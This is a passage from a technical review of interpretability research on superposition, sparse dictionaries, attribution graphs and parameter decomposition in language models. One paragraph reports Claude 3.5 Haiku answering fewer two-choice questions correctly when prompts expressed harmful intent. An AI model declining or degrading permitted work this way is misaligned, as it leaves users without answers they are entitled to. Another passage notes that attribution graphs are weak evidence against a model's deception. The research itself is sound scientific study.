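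Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the correction mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activations from one prompt's to the other's. For some pairs, the output plateaued near the first prompt's and then switched abruptly to the second's. For others, it changed steadily. The plateaus became flatter as the altered activations passed through more layers. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference. MLP blocks are the layers of neurons that the theory describes, so the plateaus arise where a correction mechanism would be. But stacked nonlinear layers can also sharpen the boundary between two predictions without correcting interference.

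Heimersheim and Mendel also predicted that activations built from sparse-autoencoder units would have plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that they don't. The units may not match the model's features, or plateaus may depend on something that a sum of features leaves out. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) found that stable regions are much larger than the regions where the network is exactly linear, so a plateau probably involves many neurons.

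### Feature directions in six models

A correction mechanism must preserve changes along feature directions while suppressing noise in other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built candidate feature directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then measured how large a perturbation was needed to leave the plateau, first along single directions and then along mixtures of two.

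They summarise the result with an exponent p. A perturbation with two components leaves the plateau when xᵖ + yᵖ = 1, where x and y are the components' sizes, each divided by the size at which that component alone would leave the plateau. If the two directions are equally sensitive and p = 2, an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is higher, the mixture has to be larger, by up to 41% when the two directions' thresholds are fully independent.

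An exponent of 2 would rule out the kind of correction that superposition needs, because the response would then be a quadratic form, which can favour at most d independent directions in a d-dimensional space. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. The last column is calculated from the median p.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size of an equal mixture |
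|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder units | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
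| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The contrast directions also had p above 2 in five other models, with the six models ranging from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Given the earlier trouble with baselines, the random pairs are the most important control. They go through the same averaging as the contrast directions but share no concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

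The effect is real but small. If the formula also held for noise spread evenly over 100 features, the noise would need to be only about 35% larger than a change to a single feature to leave the plateau. The true effect could be larger, because the contrast directions are only approximations of the model's features. In a toy network with up to 16 times as many features as neurons, the true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave only 2.3 to 2.6. However, that network has random weights and an unusual activation function, so its exact values are weak evidence about language models.

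Even a high p would not establish superposition, because a network could give every feature its own dimension and threshold, and those directions would also have p above 2. The experiment used 33 contrast directions, far fewer than the model's d dimensions, so it didn't test whether the model favours more than d directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider a mechanism that returns activations to the curved surface where real activations lie, without relying on fixed feature directions. The early results of their search for directions with high p included some that did not otherwise behave like features.

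In their post about the paper, they call the result the first empirical evidence of computation in superposition outside toy models, but write that they "cannot directly show that computation in superposition happens". Heimersheim also co-wrote the main GPT-2 studies, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Combinations a probe can read

Other evidence comes from linear probes, which are linear readouts trained on labelled examples. Marks (2024) found that these probes could read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of concepts from a language model's activations. The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is present. No linear readout of the two features can compute it. Its worst error is at least ½, by the same argument that gives at least ¼ for an AND, and always answering ½ would do as well. A successful probe therefore shows that the network has combined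 the two concepts nonlinearly.

Being able to read the XOR of two features from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The XOR of x and y equals x + y − 2(x AND y), so a layer that makes the features and their AND readable also makes their XOR readable. Hänni and colleagues proved that random layers already do this for every pair of features. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a function is readable and whether later layers use it. A copy of the model with random weights is a useful baseline, but beating it isn't enough to show use. Training may have only made the two features clearer, which would also make their XOR easier to read.

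A researcher could test whether the model uses the XOR by changing the XOR reading while keeping both concept readings fixed, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the XOR predicts. This is hard for arbitrary pairs of concepts because there may be no behaviour that should depend on their XOR. Combinations that help predict text are better candidates.

### Neurons for compound words

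Compound words are a good example because "social security" predicts different text from "social" or "security" alone. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied compounds with sparse probes, which use only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers of Pythia language models, they found single neurons that distinguished a compound from other word pairs containing one of its words. These neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other pairs.

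This resembles the random-subset layer, in which each neuron helps compute many ANDs and a group of neurons together identifies a single AND. But the three neurons might instead detect three simpler properties that occur together only in that compound. For example, one could respond to political terms, another to phrases about money and the third to a grammatical pattern. Each neuron would then have its own feature, and there would be no superposition.

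The study wasn't designed to find more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues say that this remains untested. It did test what happens when some neurons are disabled. Disabling a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a feature well and still have little effect on a larger model's loss.

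### A scaling law for the output layer

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* offers indirect evidence from how loss falls as models get wider. If many feature directions are spread roughly evenly over d dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/d. If the loss comes mainly from this interference, doubling the width should halve the loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The paper's toy models followed this rule when superposition was strong, although the exponent changed when feature frequencies fell off steeply. For open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so the width-dependent part of the loss falls by a factor of about 1.9 when the width doubles.

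The comparison treats every token as a feature and examines only the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each token. A language model usually has far more tokens than dimensions, so the rows of this matrix can't all be perpendicular, and some overlap is expected. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison does not measure intermediate layers. It also concerns how the model represents tokens, not how it computes new features, and a matching exponent can't rule out other causes of the same scaling. A better test would vary the interference at a fixed width and check whether the loss changed as predicted.

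### Features that don't fit on one line

Some evidence conflicts with the theory's description of features as separate directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent days, months and years on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Replacing the activations in these subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models use them. In a counting task, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a curved representation that a sparse dictionary breaks into many separate units.

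These findings make it harder to count a model's features. A circle of months is superposition if each month is a feature, because it holds twelve features in two dimensions, but not if the month is a single two-dimensional feature. A large dictionary may contain many units for one curved feature, so its size isn't a reliable count of m. A circle also isn't conclusive evidence of a two-dimensional feature, because a layer can produce one by compressing correlated one-dimensional features.

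Curved features also affect the theory of computation in superposition. Moving three months ahead is a rotation of the circle of months. Errors could therefore build up, as they did in the hand-built network of rotations, unless a correction layer rounded the result to one of the twelve positions.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they may seem, because perpendicular features also produce them when the features don't line up with individual neurons. In the residual stream, no operation acts on each coordinate separately, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with coordinates. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns among the inputs that most activate random directions about as often as among those that most activate trained neurons. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained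 model comes from superposition.

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They note that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition. By superposition they mean representing more features than dimensions. The case for computing more features than neurons is weaker still, because it also requires evidence that the neurons do the computation and that later layers use the results.

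### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to count the combinations that one layer computes and the model uses. Two-word compounds suit this test because each is an AND of two known words, a computer can label them automatically, and English has many more of them than the 3,072 neurons in each of GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks. Researchers could choose 10,000 compounds and try to read each one from the neurons of one early layer. Each readout should stay low when only one of the two words is present, and it should work better than a readout from the layer's input or from a layer with random weights.

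The next step would be to replace the neuron activity for one compound with that of another, without changing the representation of the words. If the model uses the compound, its predictions should change to fit the second compound. Suppose more than 3,072 compounds passed both tests, and no set of 3,072 or fewer simpler features explained the neurons' activity equally well. That would be strong evidence that the layer computes more features than it has neurons. If the number of compounds that passed levelled off well below 3,072 as more were tested, the layer probably doesn't compute more features than it has neurons, at least for compounds.

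The same experiment could test error correction without guessing the feature directions. Researchers could add a weak false signal for an absent compound and check whether later layers remove it, while a strong signal still changes the prediction. But compounds are an easy case, because only a few nearby words matter at each position. A positive result would show that training can produce shared computation in a language model, but not that it does so when hundreds of features are active at once.

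## What sparse dictionaries miss and what a theory would have to add

In an experiment on compound words, the researcher knows in advance which features to look for and so doesn't need a dictionary. To find most other features, researchers rely on sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These methods are already useful, but they fail in several ways, and a theory of computation in superposition could explain some but not all of them.

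### What dictionaries can do

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found units in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to errors in code and to deception. Many units respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Setting selected units to high values changed the model's output in ways that matched the units' descriptions.

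In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the prompts expressed harmful intent. Suppressing one unit associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. Shi and colleagues, who review this result, note that it did not include a broad check for side effects.

Marks and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary to repair a classifier built on a 2023 model with 70 million parameters. The classifier had to recognise professions from text, but gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. On balanced data, its accuracy was 24% for the group it classified least accurately. A person examined the 67 dictionary units that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 76%, while switching off 55 random units changed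 nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger 2024 model, the same procedure raised the worst group's accuracy from 18% to only 50%.

Simpler methods usually work better for concepts that a researcher can name in advance. When Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, methods trained on labelled examples beat dictionary units. They also measured steering on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.24, and dictionary units scored 0.17. Part of the problem was the choice of units. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose them with labelled examples, their scores approached those of a finetuning method, though prompting remained better. A dictionary can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which these comparisons don't measure.

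### The missing part of the activations

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the gains shrink as the dictionaries grow. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained fraction of variance as 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317, where n is the number of units. This gives 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 units, 25% for 131,000 and 22% for a million. The formula approaches 18.6% as n grows, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they studied.

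The error that sparse dictionaries leave affects the model. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. In their replacement tests, each part raised the language model's loss in proportion to its size.

Explained variance is a poor measure of what a dictionary has missed. In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vectors for concepts into two parts. The part along directions that strongly affect which words the model produces held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and still miss the part with the larger effect. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test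 whether dictionaries capture that part.

### Absorbed and split features

Some errors come from the training objective itself. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions. A correct dictionary needs two active units on "short", so a penalty that adds up the unit activations is 2. If the "short" unit instead writes both directions while the S unit stays inactive, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty falls to 1. Some penalties also multiply each activation by the length of its unit's direction, but they still fall, to √2.

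This error is called absorption. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma-2-2B, where a unit for words starting with S failed to respond to "short". A separate unit for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Someone who used the S unit as a detector would miss this word, even if the unit's top examples looked convincing.

Larger dictionaries can also split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data with only two clusters, so two units were enough to identify each point's cluster. But a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 units scored better on the training objective than the best two-unit dictionary. Finer units are therefore not good evidence that the model itself makes finer distinctions.

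Both errors can occur without superposition. The two directions in the absorption example don't overlap, so a theory of superposition wouldn't prevent the problem. Preventing it would take a different training objective, or some way to check units against the computation that uses them.

### Different runs and nearly random directions

If a dictionary recovered the model's own features, another training run should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared between runs. Agreement can be much higher for small dictionaries. Leask and colleagues (2025) found a close match for 94% of the 3,072 units in one dictionary.

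The features that change between runs may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have weak individual effects, and many respond to rare surface details of the text. Together, though, they often span the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. When two runs produce different directions within the same plane, the plane may be a better unit of description than any one direction.

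*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known features from artificial data. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of units active on every input, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

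Korznikov and colleagues used nearly random dictionaries as a control on real language models. Each unit's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on automated tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detection of concepts with single units (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72).

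The control allows more learning than "nearly random" suggests, because the constrained units could still have moved a long way towards real features. A cosine similarity of 0.8 permits a rotation of 37 degrees, which is enough to bring a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature to a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

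Completely frozen directions are a cleaner control. They matched the trained dictionary on concept detection at one sparsity level, but scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, where trained directions scored 0.72 to 0.74. In another type of autoencoder, freezing the directions cut the explained variance from 85% to 58%. Shi and colleagues also cite a test on a known circuit in GPT-2 Small in which frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. Learned directions matter, but several popular scores barely reflect the difference. Scores for automatic descriptions are especially weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they don't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

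### Error nodes in attribution graphs

If an analyst replaced every layer with a transcoder, the errors would build up from layer to layer. To prevent this in an attribution graph, researchers run the original model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and record the difference between each layer's output and its transcoder's output. They add that difference back to the graph as an error node. For example, if a layer adds 1 to the score for "Paris" and the transcoder's units account for 0.7, the error node supplies the other 0.3.

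The error node guarantees that the graph matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The node also doesn't explain how the layer produced the missing 0.3, so an analyst who traces the answer backwards through the graph has to stop at that node.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), as reported by Shi and colleagues, measured how much of the influence from input to output avoids every error node. In an 18-layer model, the share was 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer and 61% with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can write to several later layers. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, the other 39% passed through at least one error node.

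Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths help explain the improvement, and a rough calculation supports this. The share of influence at each step that came from units rather than error nodes rose only from 78% to 80%, but the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Compounding these shares over the average path gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the measured shares. At 80% per step, only 11% of the influence along a ten-step path would avoid error nodes, so long computations will be much harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) judged that graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

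### Interference weights in the simplest case

To describe what a model does on every input, not just one prompt, an analyst has to deal with interference weights. Olah and colleagues study them by treating the 2022 toy model as a set of tiny circuits, each copying one feature to its own output.

The smallest example stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension. Multiplying the writing and reading directions gives a connection of 1 from each feature to its own output and −1 to the other output, so output 1 is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The −1 is unnecessary in a circuit that only copies feature 1.

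Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, which is the weight the circuit would have if it did not need to share dimensions. The second is based on whether the loss rises or falls when a connection is removed. The table applies both definitions to output 1, using squared error as the loss and assuming that each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0.

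| Connection to output 1 | Observed weight | Ideal weight | Interference | Change in loss if removed | Change at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p − p² | +0.0099 |
| From feature 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −p² | −0.0001 |

An analyst can't tell the useful connection from the interference by size, because the two are equally large. They differ in their effect on the loss, since removing the −1 corrects the output when both features are active. But this removal is possible only in a calculation, because in the network both connections pass through the same single dimension.

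The example also creates a problem for methods that treat a network's weights as the sum of its circuits. If the network has to double both features, a single weight of 2 on the shared dimension is enough, but adding one doubling circuit for each feature would give a weight of 4.

In a larger toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the useful weights agreed between two training runs while the interference weights did not. Checking the loss for every connection is impractical in a large model because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them.

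*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder for the neurons and wrote out the about 331 million connections between tokens, features and outputs. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

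Turner and colleagues then ranked connections by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, which moved "E" up to second place for "IN". Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But the remaining 30% is still about 100 million connections, far more than the number of weights in the original network. They conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, and that a sparser description probably needs better features.

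### Features of the activations and features of the model

Those better features may be impossible to find from activations alone, as researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). Activations reflect patterns in the data as well as the model's computation. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to look at how the model uses the activations.

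One of their examples involves objects that are blue or red, and square or circular. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the model has four features, and each object activates two of them. A dictionary could learn these four features, or it could learn the combinations "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", with only one unit active for each object. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though no later layer uses them.

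Computation in superposition makes it harder for a sparse dictionary to isolate the directions a network uses. A layer might approximate x² by combining ten ReLU neurons. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations gives the answer, and the other nine are by-products. If a layer with 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions like this, their ten-dimensional spaces would have to overlap. A dictionary trained on the layer's activations would mix useful directions with by-products. Many of its units might still look meaningful, because each would respond mostly to inputs for one function.

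Transcoders use both a layer's input and its output, but that isn't always enough to tell which patterns the model uses. Suppose the activations lie on a curve because of some pattern in the data, and the layer only rotates them. A transcoder would break the curve into separate units even if the model never uses the pattern.

Several commenters thought the title was too strong. One argued that combined units still show which concepts the model represents, and that adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red". Others pointed out that interventions can reveal which features affect the output. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which lose no information. They added that anyone who uses later computations to correct the features concedes their main point, but they agreed that they had no conclusive argument.

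The commenters have a good case for detection and intervention. The person who repaired the profession classifier needed units that separated gender from profession, but those units didn't have to be the model's exact features. Reading an algorithm requires units closer to the model's own features, because a circuit drawn with the wrong units can contain many connections that those features would not need.

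The Apollo researchers suggested using several layers at once or decomposing the weights directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the second approach, parameter decomposition, should avoid feature splitting. But one commenter noted that identical weights could be safe for one task and unsafe for another, so an analyst also has to know what the inputs mean.

### Five things a finished theory should supply

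Better features alone would not be enough to read a network's algorithm. A finished theory should also let an analyst answer the following:

1. Which functions does a layer compute? For the ten neurons that approximate x², listing ten active units isn't enough. The theory should identify them as one function and give its largest error. It should do the same when thousands of functions share the layer, and its description should hold for every permitted input, not just one prompt.

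2. Which connections are real and which are interference? In Turner and colleagues' network, the theory should keep the connection from "IN" to "E" and reject the larger one to "utions". It should do this without a separate test of all 331 million connections, since that approach can't scale to a large model.

3. Which readable features does the model use? A probe can read the XOR of two concepts that no later layer may ever combine. GPT-2 Small represents the days of the week on a clean circle, yet according to Shi and colleagues it answers only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. The theory should predict from the later weights whether the model uses the circle, and an intervention could then test the prediction.

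4. What does the unexplained remainder contain? It might hold rare features, curved or dense structure, partly finished computations, or plain fitting errors. A larger dictionary might capture the rare features but could leave dense structure behind. The answer matters for safety. If 39% of the influence on an output passes through error nodes, the lack of a deception unit in the graph is weak evidence that deception played no part.

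5. How often do rare failures occur? If interference causes a failure once in a billion tokens, a test on ten million tokens has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A model that processes a trillion tokens would fail about a thousand times. Existing formulas predict rates of this kind only for random directions and independent features. An attacker could also search for the inputs that cause failures. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), so connections that hardly matter on average may still matter here.

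## Methods that read computation from the weights

A sparse dictionary learns from activations, so it can pick up patterns in the data that the model never uses. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components of the same length. The components should have three properties:

- **Faithful:** they add up to the original weights.
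- **Minimal:** the network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- **Simple:** each one acts along few directions in few layers.

Each property rules out a useless decomposition. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful and minimal, since each input needs only one component, but it isn't simple. A separate component for every weight is faithful and simple, but it isn't minimal, because most inputs would need a large share of the components. Components that reproduce the network's outputs but are unrelated to its weights could be minimal and simple, but they aren't faithful.

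In the example of three features in a plane, the weight matrix W has three columns, one for each feature's direction. The natural components are three matrices that each keep one column and have zeros in the other two. If only feature 1 is active, its component alone gives the same output as the full network. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can't find these three components because it produces at most as many parts as the matrix has independent directions, which is two here.

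### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind in January 2025. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects each output. These estimates are called attributions.
2. Keep the components with the largest attributions, add them together and run the network with only those weights. The user sets k, the average number to keep per input.
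3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output from the selected components. The simplicity loss is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the selected components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With p = ½, one singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two of ½ give 1.41, so minimising this loss favours components that act along few directions.

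The method recovered the known structure of three kinds of toy network. In a version of the 2022 toy model with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the components pointed in nearly the same directions as the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. In the network that computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function. Mixing explains that network's low loss, but its functions do share neurons, so it is still a fair test of whether a decomposition can separate them. Removing half of the components, all unrelated to the active input, usually changed the output only slightly. The exceptions involved components that also carried part of a second function. The third network spread the same 50 neurons over two layers and gave similar results, but more of its components carried part of a second function.

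### Stochastic decomposition

This first method was hard to scale because every component took as much memory as the whole network. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of k, and it relied on gradients, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed the method to deal with all three problems.

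The method uses rank-one subcomponents in place of full components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction within a single matrix. For a matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can separate computations in superposition. An analyst can later group subcomponents that act together into full components.

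Instead of choosing k, they trained small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1, on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so one with g = 1 is left unchanged and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The first of the method's four losses is the faithfulness loss from before. The next two measure the change in output, first with random reductions in every matrix and then with reductions in one matrix at a time. The fourth penalises high importances, so that g stays high only where the output depends on the subcomponent.

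The reductions must be random because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would wrongly treat both as unimportant. Random reductions usually leave more of one than of the other, which changes the output, so the method has to mark both as important.

On the toy model with 40 features, the directions now matched almost perfectly and the lengths were correct to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix, which copies its input, into a toy model with five features. The method had 20 subcomponents available per matrix, and it used five for the features and two for the identity matrix. The attribution-based method failed on this network. A transcoder could keep splitting such a matrix into finer units, but extra subcomponents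 would no longer add up to the original weights.

The stochastic method also corrected an earlier result about the network with 50 neurons. Both methods split the input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. The attribution-based method also split the output weights into 100 parts, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k. However, the stochastic method also gave roughly 100 parts when the penalty on importances was too high. In that case, high output error was a warning sign, and they knew the network's structure well enough to recognise the mistake, but nobody knows a language model's structure that well.

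### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a revised method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices outside the embeddings, about 28 million weights in total. The revised method assigns any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents to a remainder, which it always treats as unimportant.

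The main change was to add an adversary that also searches for reductions that change the output as much as possible, because random reductions rarely hit the most damaging combination. Without this search during training, an adversary could make the decomposed model's predictions worse than random guesses by changing only supposedly unimportant parts.

A second change came from the theory of computation in superposition. In Gibson's hand-designed "ping pong" network, 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits can merge into one rank-one subcomponent, and the earlier penalty does not favor separating them. The new penalty multiplies a subcomponent's total use by the logarithm of that use. If each of eight circuits is active 1,000 times, the penalty is 8,000 × log₂ 8,001, or about 104,000, for one merged subcomponent, and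 about 80,000 in total for eight separate ones.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 active on each token. The table shows how well parts of the decomposition predict text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
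|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together retain nearly all of the model's performance, but the few marked as important on each token don't. The decomposition also remains vulnerable to adversarial reductions. The KL divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160 steps, at which point the predictions were useless.

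Requiring a network that computes in superposition to resist an adversary completely would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add an error of 0.001 with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the circuits with negative errors leaves about 5,000 positive errors, which add up to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point using theoretical models of circuits in superposition, but they don't know how much resistance a good decomposition needs.

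The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available subcomponents was increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all of their extra units. The decomposition also gave a lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

Several subcomponents correspond to recognisable steps in the model's computation. One pair, in the query and key matrices of an attention layer, makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Another pair helps the model close an angle bracket. On one prompt, the model predicted the closing bracket with probability 0.547, and removing that pair reduced the probability to 0.046. A graph of 14 subcomponents made the right prediction when the others were switched off, but it failed completely under adversarial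 reductions. A small circuit can therefore give the right answer while leaving out much of the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand, redirecting the output of a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons so that the model predicted surprised faces. A small update to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, did better than the hand edit. When trained on only ten examples, the update caused less disruption than the hand edit near emoticons but more in other text. They call the case cherry-picked because the model happened to have subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

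The number of subcomponents gives little sign that this model computes more functions than it has neurons. Each layer's MLP block has 3,072 neurons, but the two middle layers used only 848 and 1,943 subcomponents across all six of their matrices combined. The first and last layers used 3,709 and 3,472, but these were also spread over six matrices. This fits Bushnaq's earlier doubts about GPT-2 Small. The counts are weak evidence, though, because the decomposition could miss rarely used circuits or merge several of them.

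The decomposition also doesn't give a readable algorithm. Its graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affects another, but not how subcomponents combine at each neuron's nonlinear function. An analyst would need to know this to calculate the model's output, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on it.

Compute may also limit the method. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights it helps to decompose. At the same ratio, a model with 100 billion weights would need an importance network with about 2 trillion parameters. Better designs might need far fewer parameters, and decomposing only the parts of the model relevant to one kind of text could take less compute.

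### An algorithm with a guarantee

Parameter decomposition has no guarantee of finding the right components. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved a guarantee for a simpler problem, where the unknown function is a sum of responses to single features:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₘ(vₘ · x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction in d dimensions, and σᵢ describes how the output responds to the reading of that feature. There can be many more features than dimensions. The algorithm chooses inputs and receives the value of f at each one, with a small error, but it has no access to the weights.

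The theorem assumes that no response is steeper than some limit L, that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ, and that the error in the received values is very small. Under these conditions, the algorithm almost certainly recovers f to any chosen accuracy for all inputs up to a chosen length R. It also finds the direction of every feature whose response differs enough from a straight line, except that it can't tell v from −v. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with d, m, L, R, 1/γ and the inverse of the accuracy. Liu doesn't give the degree of the polynomial in the theorem, so it isn't clear that the algorithm would be practical for a layer of realistic size.

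No algorithm can separate features with linear responses, because f depends on them only through a weighted sum of their directions. For the others, the algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a combination of waves. The function σ(v · x) varies only along v, so all of its waves run in that direction. The transform of f is therefore concentrated on m lines, one for each feature. The algorithm tests regions of frequency space, discards those with almost no Fourier weight and subdivides the rest until it has located the lines. Searching a grid instead would take time exponential in d.

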